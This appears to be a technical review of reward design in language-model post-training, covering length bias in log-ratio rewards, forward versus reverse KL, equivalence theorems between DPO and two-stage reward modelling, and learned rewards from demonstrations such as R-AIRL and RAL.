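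The incentive to write long responses is strong even for mild extrapolation. Suppose both models end the response with probability 1% after each token, and their choices of the other tokens differ by 0.1 nats on average. At λ = 1, the total probability of all responses of a given length falls by 1% for each extra token. At λ = 2, their total weight is multiplied by at least 0.99 × e^0.1 ≈ 1.09 for each extra token, so the optimal policy writes until it hits the length limit. The same happens for any λ above about 1.1. The effect is weaker in real models, because they differ less late in a response and both often give stopping a high probability once the answer is complete.

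An update that counts only the next token's reward creates a much weaker incentive to avoid ending the response. In this example, normalizing token by token at λ = 2 lowers the chance of ending only from 1% to roughly 0.8%. Yang and colleagues used such an update, but their students' responses still got longer as λ increased. They suggest that this comes from a length bias in the implicit reward. However, their teachers also wrote longer answers than the reference model, and extrapolation would exaggerate that difference too.

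Zhang and colleagues stopped the runaway growth by giving the whole reward at the last token. This stabilized training, but the total reward is unchanged, so a longer response can still receive more. Moving the reward to the end changes how quickly it affects earlier tokens. With their PPO settings, a reward at the end of a response counts for only 0.6% as much 100 tokens earlier, unless the critic has learned to predict it.

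Their AlpacaEval results suggest that some of the incentive remained. The benchmark reports a plain win rate and one that corrects for length. In the runs with GPT-4 responses in the fine-tuning data, the two moved in opposite directions:

| Model | Plain win rate, before and after PPO | Length-controlled, before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.2 → 21.2 | 22.6 → 21.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.3 → 23.5 | 19.7 → 19.2 |

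In the runs fine-tuned on Tulu alone, the length-controlled win rate rose from 9.0 to 12.5 for Mistral and from 9.5 to 11.9 for Llama. Length therefore explains part of the AlpacaEval gain in these runs and apparently all of it in the others.

Leaving out the denominator creates the opposite bias, toward short answers. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total reward and the policy learns to stop early. When Li and colleagues used log πS alone, their models won only 40% to 51% of comparisons with the fine-tuned models. They say that using the halfway checkpoint as the denominator cancels the length bias, but it leaves a slight bias toward longer answers, because the average reward per token becomes KL(πS||π_half), which is positive. This is probably much smaller than the KL to π0, but the penalty in their runs was too weak to offset even a small amount. Some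 of their wins may therefore reflect longer answers.

Watson and colleagues had the same problem with robots. Their rewards were usually positive, which encourages an agent to keep going. This suited tasks such as walking but not tasks that should end once the robot has picked up an object. They subtracted the reward's upper bound so that every step was penalized. A trainer could also penalize a language model for each token but would have to choose the size of the penalty. A KL penalty to the base model with β = 1 sets that size automatically.

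### When the ratio follows the policy

The fixed numerator also limits how far this reward can push a policy in the wrong direction. *Beyond Imitation* and *Self-Rewarding PPO* both freeze πS when reinforcement learning starts. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* includes a test that uses the current policy as the numerator, updated every round, with no KL penalty. Its method also subtracts the policy's average log-ratio at each prefix, which removes the reward for length.

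The expected update is then the gradient of KL(π||π0), so training only pushes the policy away from its base model. Any accidental preference that one round strengthens receives a larger reward in the next. The responses of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model shrank from about 1,750 tokens to six by round 180 of 272. The model scored zero on all six mathematics benchmarks.

The full method avoids this by keeping an update only where a separate teacher model favours the same direction. With that filter, the updated ratio raised the student's average from 25.0% to 52.6%, compared with 42.9% for ordinary distillation. Freezing the numerator at the initial student, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues did, gave an average of 34.5% even with the same filter.

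The same experiments show why a model's own ratio needs such a filter. In mathematical answers, the average magnitude of the log-ratio between the post-trained student and its base was 4.1 times as large for style and formatting tokens as for mathematical tokens. The filter reduced this factor to 3.1. Without a teacher, extrapolating the ratio would therefore change the average style token much more than the average mathematical token.

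## What a separately trained reward can add to imitation

Reinforcement learning on an exact log-ratio reward has the same optimum as supervised fine-tuning, the demonstration distribution pD, when the reward and the KL penalty have equal weight. This result assumes a model that can represent pD, unlimited demonstrations for every prompt, and training to convergence. If reinforcement learning does better in practice, at least one of these assumptions must fail in a way that hurts fine-tuning more.

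### When no available policy matches the demonstrators

A small model may be unable to represent the responses of a much stronger demonstrator. The direction of the KL then matters, because among the policies the model can represent, fine-tuning moves toward the one with the lowest forward KL, while reinforcement learning moves toward the one with the lowest reverse KL.

Suppose a prompt has two good answers and one mistake, and the model can represent only two policies.

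| | First answer | Mistake | Second answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out policy | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Concentrated policy | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Fine-tuning selects the spread-out policy, even though that policy makes the mistake a third of the time. The concentrated policy gives the second answer only a tenth as often as the demonstrators do, which alone adds 1.12 to its forward KL. Reinforcement learning selects the concentrated policy because the spread-out policy's mistakes add 0.93 to its reverse KL.

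For a user who wants one good answer, the concentrated policy is clearly better, with a success rate of 95% against 67%. But its answers are less diverse. Four samples include the second answer 93% of the time when they come from the demonstrators, 80% when they come from the spread-out policy, and 19% when they come from the concentrated policy. This loss matters if users want alternatives, or if a later round of reinforcement learning needs varied samples to choose from.

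Reverse KL doesn't favor answers for being good, either. If the first answer were a popular misconception, the concentrated policy would give it 90% of the time.

Fine-tuning matched or exceeded the demonstrations on harmlessness but fell short of them on helpfulness. Sun and van der Schaar explain this by the difference between the two directions of KL, since a few kinds of response are enough for harmlessness, while good responses vary more for helpfulness. Their evidence is only suggestive, because they used a different model for each task and did not test the reverse KL directly.

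The loss of diversity is not inevitable. Zeng and colleagues cite an inverse reinforcement learning method that kept its diversity while improving task performance.

### The equivalence theorems

Training a separate reward first could also help when demonstrations are limited, if the reward generalizes from them better than a policy does. Swamy and colleagues examined this possibility most closely, though for preference labels rather than demonstrations. Their equivalence proof shows when a separate reward makes no difference.

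Any policy π defines a reward, log π(y|x), which is a sum over tokens. DPO without a reference model fits this reward to preference labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, which gives a policy, π̂, in one step. The two-stage alternative fits a reward model that scores whole responses, then finds the policy that maximizes the average reward plus the policy's entropy, with equal weights.

Suppose the reward model can express exactly the functions log π(y|x) that the policies define, and no others. Both methods then minimize the same loss over the same functions, so the reward model learns r̂(y) = log π̂(y|x). The best policy for this reward is proportional to

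exp(r̂(y)) = π̂(y|x),

which already sums to one. The second stage therefore returns the policy that the one-step method had found. If the model can represent the best policy, a second theorem gives the same result for DPO and a KL penalty to a reference model.

Both theorems assume exact optimization, but they hold for any number of labels and any coverage of the possible responses. A third theorem, on a linear version of SPIN, extends the equivalence to demonstrations.

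The data-processing inequality, the information-theory result behind the argument that a reward model can only lose information, leads to a similar expectation. In principle, a trainer who had the reward could even calculate the best policy without drawing any samples.

### The summarization experiments

In practice, the two-stage method performed better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 93,000 preference pairs. They started the policy and the reward model from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained both on the same pairs. The reward model differed only in an added linear layer that produced the score.

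The one-step method ran DPO on the human labels. The two-stage method sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. Both used the same optimizer and settings, so only the training pairs differed.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method led by 10 to 12 points in win rate. The lead stayed about the same when training used smaller fractions of the preference data. A round of the two-stage method also improved a policy that had already trained with DPO on the human labels, even though the reward model was trained on the same labels. This last gain also appeared in a combined measure of fit to the preference data and distance from the reference model, so it isn't just an artifact of using GPT-4o as the judge.

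Swamy and colleagues then looked for evidence against several explanations.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are more informative | Their labels come from a reward model that learned from the original data |
| The two-stage method controls the KL better | Both methods used the same form of KL control |
| Extra samples make optimization easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate |
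| Reward models make better use of varied data | A further round still helped when all the training summaries came from one model |
| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses | They were already better on held-out pairs like those in training |

They don't claim to have ruled these factors out completely. The last explanation is partly right, since the separate reward model was also the best at selecting summaries from new samples. But it doesn't explain why two models with the same starting point and data differ even on familiar kinds of pairs.

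### Is checking easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that a good reward is often simpler than the policy that maximizes it. In their maze example, a model that judges routes only has to learn that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is good, while one that finds routes has to learn which way to turn at every junction. A few examples may be enough to learn to judge routes.

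Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions, even when they can represent complicated ones. On this view, a reward model finds a simple rule that fits the labels, and reinforcement learning then searches only among the policies that are optimal for simple rules. Direct training searches among all policies and needs more data to find a good one. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage method is equivalent to maximum likelihood over the smaller set of policies, provided that the model can represent the best policy for the reward. The two-stage method's advantage should disappear with unlimited data.

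DPO has the same problem, even though its log-ratio is called a reward. Its token scores already include the value of everything that may follow, so learning them is as hard as learning the policy.

If this hypothesis is right, summaries should be easier to judge than to write. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at selecting summaries as one of equal size, and that a much larger one was no better.

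They also removed the difference in difficulty in two ways. In one test, the summaries had only two words, which left little to plan. The two-stage method improved on DPO by at most about one percentage point. In the other test, the labels came from ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A judge must then know the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The two-stage method gave no improvement in this test, while a second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly.

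The hypothesis predicted these results, so they are more convincing evidence for it than results it was devised to explain. But they could have other explanations. For example, a two-word summary leaves little room for any method to improve it.

Razin and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the poor accuracy of implicit rewards, which is that they depend on exact wording. That could explain the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L counts exact words, so sensitivity to wording wouldn't hurt accuracy there. It fits the two-word result less well, since they prove their effect even for one-token answers.

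Their Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is evidence that the difficulty of generation does not explain that poor accuracy. But it also clearly shows a model learning to check answers long before it can write them, which is when a reward should be most useful.

### From preference labels to demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues say that the same argument applies to demonstrations, but it probably applies less well. A preference label marks the better response, so a simple rule that predicts the labels has a fair chance of describing quality. With demonstrations, the simplest rule may only identify the author, so a classifier that tends to learn simple rules first may learn to recognize authorship instead of quality.

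The exact log-ratio is also no simpler than the change fine-tuning has to make. Since pD(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)), the reward must capture every difference between the demonstrators and the base model. Learning it separately can save data only if those differences are simple.

Suppose the demonstrators differ from the base model only in how often they apologize. The base model apologizes in 40% of its responses and the demonstrators in 80%, which multiplies the odds of an apology by 6. If this factor is the same for every prompt, a reward of log 6 = 1.79 for any response that apologizes, whatever the wording, describes the whole difference. A trainer with one demonstration for each of 1,000 similar prompts could estimate the 80% with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A policy fitted to each prompt separately would always apologize or never apologize on that prompt, depending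 on its single demonstration.

Real policies also generalize across prompts, so a reward model's advantage depends on whether it generalizes more usefully. A simple reward needs little data, but it cannot learn what its features leave out. For example, the eight-feature reward of Wiliński and colleagues, used without prior fine-tuning, did better than fine-tuning with 500 demonstrations but worse than fine-tuning with 4,000.

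### Prompts that have no demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning needs a response for each prompt. A reward model can score the policy's own responses to any prompt, so reinforcement learning can also use prompts that nobody has answered.

In the apology example, suppose the base model apologizes only 10% of the time on a new prompt. The reward of log 6 raises this to 40%. The demonstrators would also apologize 40% of the time only if the factor of 6 holds for this prompt, and the prompt provides no information about whether it does. Fine-tuning would also change the response to this prompt, because the same parameters produce all responses. Extra prompts therefore help only if the reward model generalizes to them better than the fine-tuned policy does.

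There is little evidence for this benefit. Swamy and colleagues saw almost no effect from adding prompts, but these were more Reddit posts, and prompts from a different source might have had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues used new prompts for Self-Rewarding PPO, but their reward also pushed the policy past the fine-tuned model, which alone could explain the gain.

The evidence that a learned reward can transfer is better when the reward is used only to select among responses. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained rewards on worked solutions to reasoning problems. Using such a reward to choose the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, and the rewards transferred to other tasks and models in most of the settings tested. Selection is a milder test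 than reinforcement learning, which pushes the policy toward responses that the reward overrates.

### Compounding errors

The classic argument for learning a reward comes from robotics. Suppose a robot that copies an expert goes off course with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers. On average, it spends 4.9 steps off course in a run of 100 steps and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length of the run almost quadruples the time off course. A robot that recovered after one step would average only 0.1 and 0.2 steps off course. Demonstrations rarely show how to recover, because the expert seldom goes off course, but a robot with a reward can practice recovering.

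Zeng and colleagues cite a bound in which the performance lost to cloning grows with the square of the length, as in this example. They also cite a newer result, confirmed in experiments, that the guarantees for cloning don't get worse with length. The newer result assumes that training minimizes the cloning loss exactly. Training a neural network isn't guaranteed to do this, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how optimization errors change the result.

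Part of the problem disappears for text, because there is no unknown environment to move the model away from the demonstrations. Fine-tuning also minimizes the forward KL between whole responses, so it already accounts for how token errors add up, at least on the demonstrators' prefixes.

A low forward KL also limits how much more often the policy can fail than the demonstrators. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of responses differs between the two by at most √(KL/2). If the forward KL averages 0.0001 nats per token, a 200-token response has a KL of 0.02, and the rate of any kind of failure can exceed the demonstrators' rate by at most 10 percentage points. The limit loosens as the KL per token or the response length increases. At 0.01 nats per token, the limit for a 200-token response is 100 points, which any policy satisfies.

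A model can still write something wrong and have to continue from there. Swamy and colleagues doubt that practice helps much here, because a model that can only append tokens cannot undo a mistake unless someone gives it a way to backtrack. Models that reason before answering can partly compensate by detecting an error in their draft and writing a correction.

A log-ratio reward for the whole text gives the policy little reason to correct its mistakes. Polished demonstrations rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction, so almost every text with the mistake is a base sample. A classifier can learn from these texts that the mistake is evidence of a base sample, but it has few examples of how a demonstrator would continue after one. The policy writes many flawed drafts during training, and the reward is least reliable on them. A reward that ignores the draft and scores only the final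 answer doesn't have this problem.

The robot argument applies more directly to agents that run commands or talk with users over several turns. The model does not choose the output of a command, and one failed command can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers. Swamy and colleagues expect the two-stage method to have a larger advantage on such tasks, but their experiments cover only summaries.

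### Answers without their reasoning

Demonstrations often consist of finished answers without the reasoning that led to them. In those cases, a separate reward has an advantage that doesn't depend on generalization.

Suppose a model writes reasoning z and then an answer y. To maximize the likelihood of a demonstrated answer, fine-tuning would have to sum π(z, y|x) over every z, which is impractical. The usual shortcut is to train the model to give the answer immediately, but a model that needs to reason may then be unable to match the demonstrators. A classifier can compare final answers and ignore z.

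The cancellation still works in this setting. If the reward is log pD(y) − log π0(y) for the answer alone, and the KL penalty with β = 1 covers both the reasoning and the answer, the objective becomes

−KL(π(y)||pD(y)) − E_π[KL(π(z|y)||π0(z|y))].

The optimal policy gives each answer with the same probability as the demonstrators, and precedes it with the reasoning the base model would write when it reaches that answer. The target is still imitation, but the model can use its reasoning to match the demonstrators.

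Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, tested a related method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). They trained a judge model to distinguish reference answers from the current policy's answers. The reward was the judge's estimated probability that an answer was a reference. The judge saw the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning. They kept retraining it during reinforcement learning, but paused its updates whenever it became too accurate, so that the policy would still get a useful signal.

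In the Countdown-Code task, a model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target using each given number once. Fine-tuning on the reference answers reached about 45% accuracy. With a 32-billion-parameter judge and 4,000 training steps, RAL surpassed reinforcement learning with a program that checked each answer. On multiplying four-digit numbers, judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were enough for RAL to match training with an exact checker. Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the checker runs, so the comparison shows how good the learned reward can become but doesn't measure its efficiency.

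The reference answers in these tasks are always correct, so perfect imitation would mean perfect accuracy. RAL came closer to the demonstrators than fine-tuning did, but did not surpass them. A stronger baseline would sample reasoning from the original model, keep the samples that end in the reference answer, and fine-tune on those. For multiplication, where only one answer is correct, comparing RAL with this baseline would test whether the judge adds anything beyond letting the model use reasoning.

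Bou and colleagues also trained models to write scientific abstracts, which no program can check. In one experiment, the reference abstracts were all biomedical but the prompt named no field. The policy learned to write biomedical abstracts, and its output remained varied. In another, scientists found it harder to tell real grant proposal abstracts from RAL's than from those of leading commercial models. This experiment tested resemblance, which is what the reward measures, and doesn't show that the proposals were better science.

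### Comparisons that include the reasoning

When the demonstrations include reasoning, fine-tuning can learn from it directly, and the results are more mixed. Fanconi and colleagues compared their method, R-AIRL, with fine-tuning on the same worked solutions, using three models and three sets of questions. R-AIRL was more accurate in seven of the nine combinations. The largest reported difference was for Qwen2.5-7B on school math problems, where R-AIRL scored 85.8% and fine-tuning 70.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning did better on the general science questions (47.2% against 43.3%) and the medical questions.

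The count of seven somewhat overstates R-AIRL's advantage, because Fanconi and colleagues tried three versions of the reward and counted the best one for each combination. The versions scored every token, every fifteenth token or only the last. The choice of version can matter more than the choice between R-AIRL and fine-tuning. On the math problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4% with the version that scored every token. Some of the wins are also small, such as 69.2% against 67.4% for Qwen3-4B on medical questions, each with a margin of error above two points.

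R-AIRL's reward also differs from a plain log-ratio because of how its classifier is trained. The positive examples include the policy's own solutions if their final answers match the demonstration, and the negative examples include expert solutions with planted errors. These labels add no information about the experts, since the answers were already in the demonstrations, but they train the classifier to score a solution by its answer rather than by whether an expert or the policy wrote it.

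In chat, the gains over supervised fine-tuning have sometimes been negligible. In the 2024 tests of Li and colleagues' implicit-reward method, IRFT, supervised fine-tuning left the 1.4-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score unchanged at 37.27, and IRFT raised it by at most 0.42 points.
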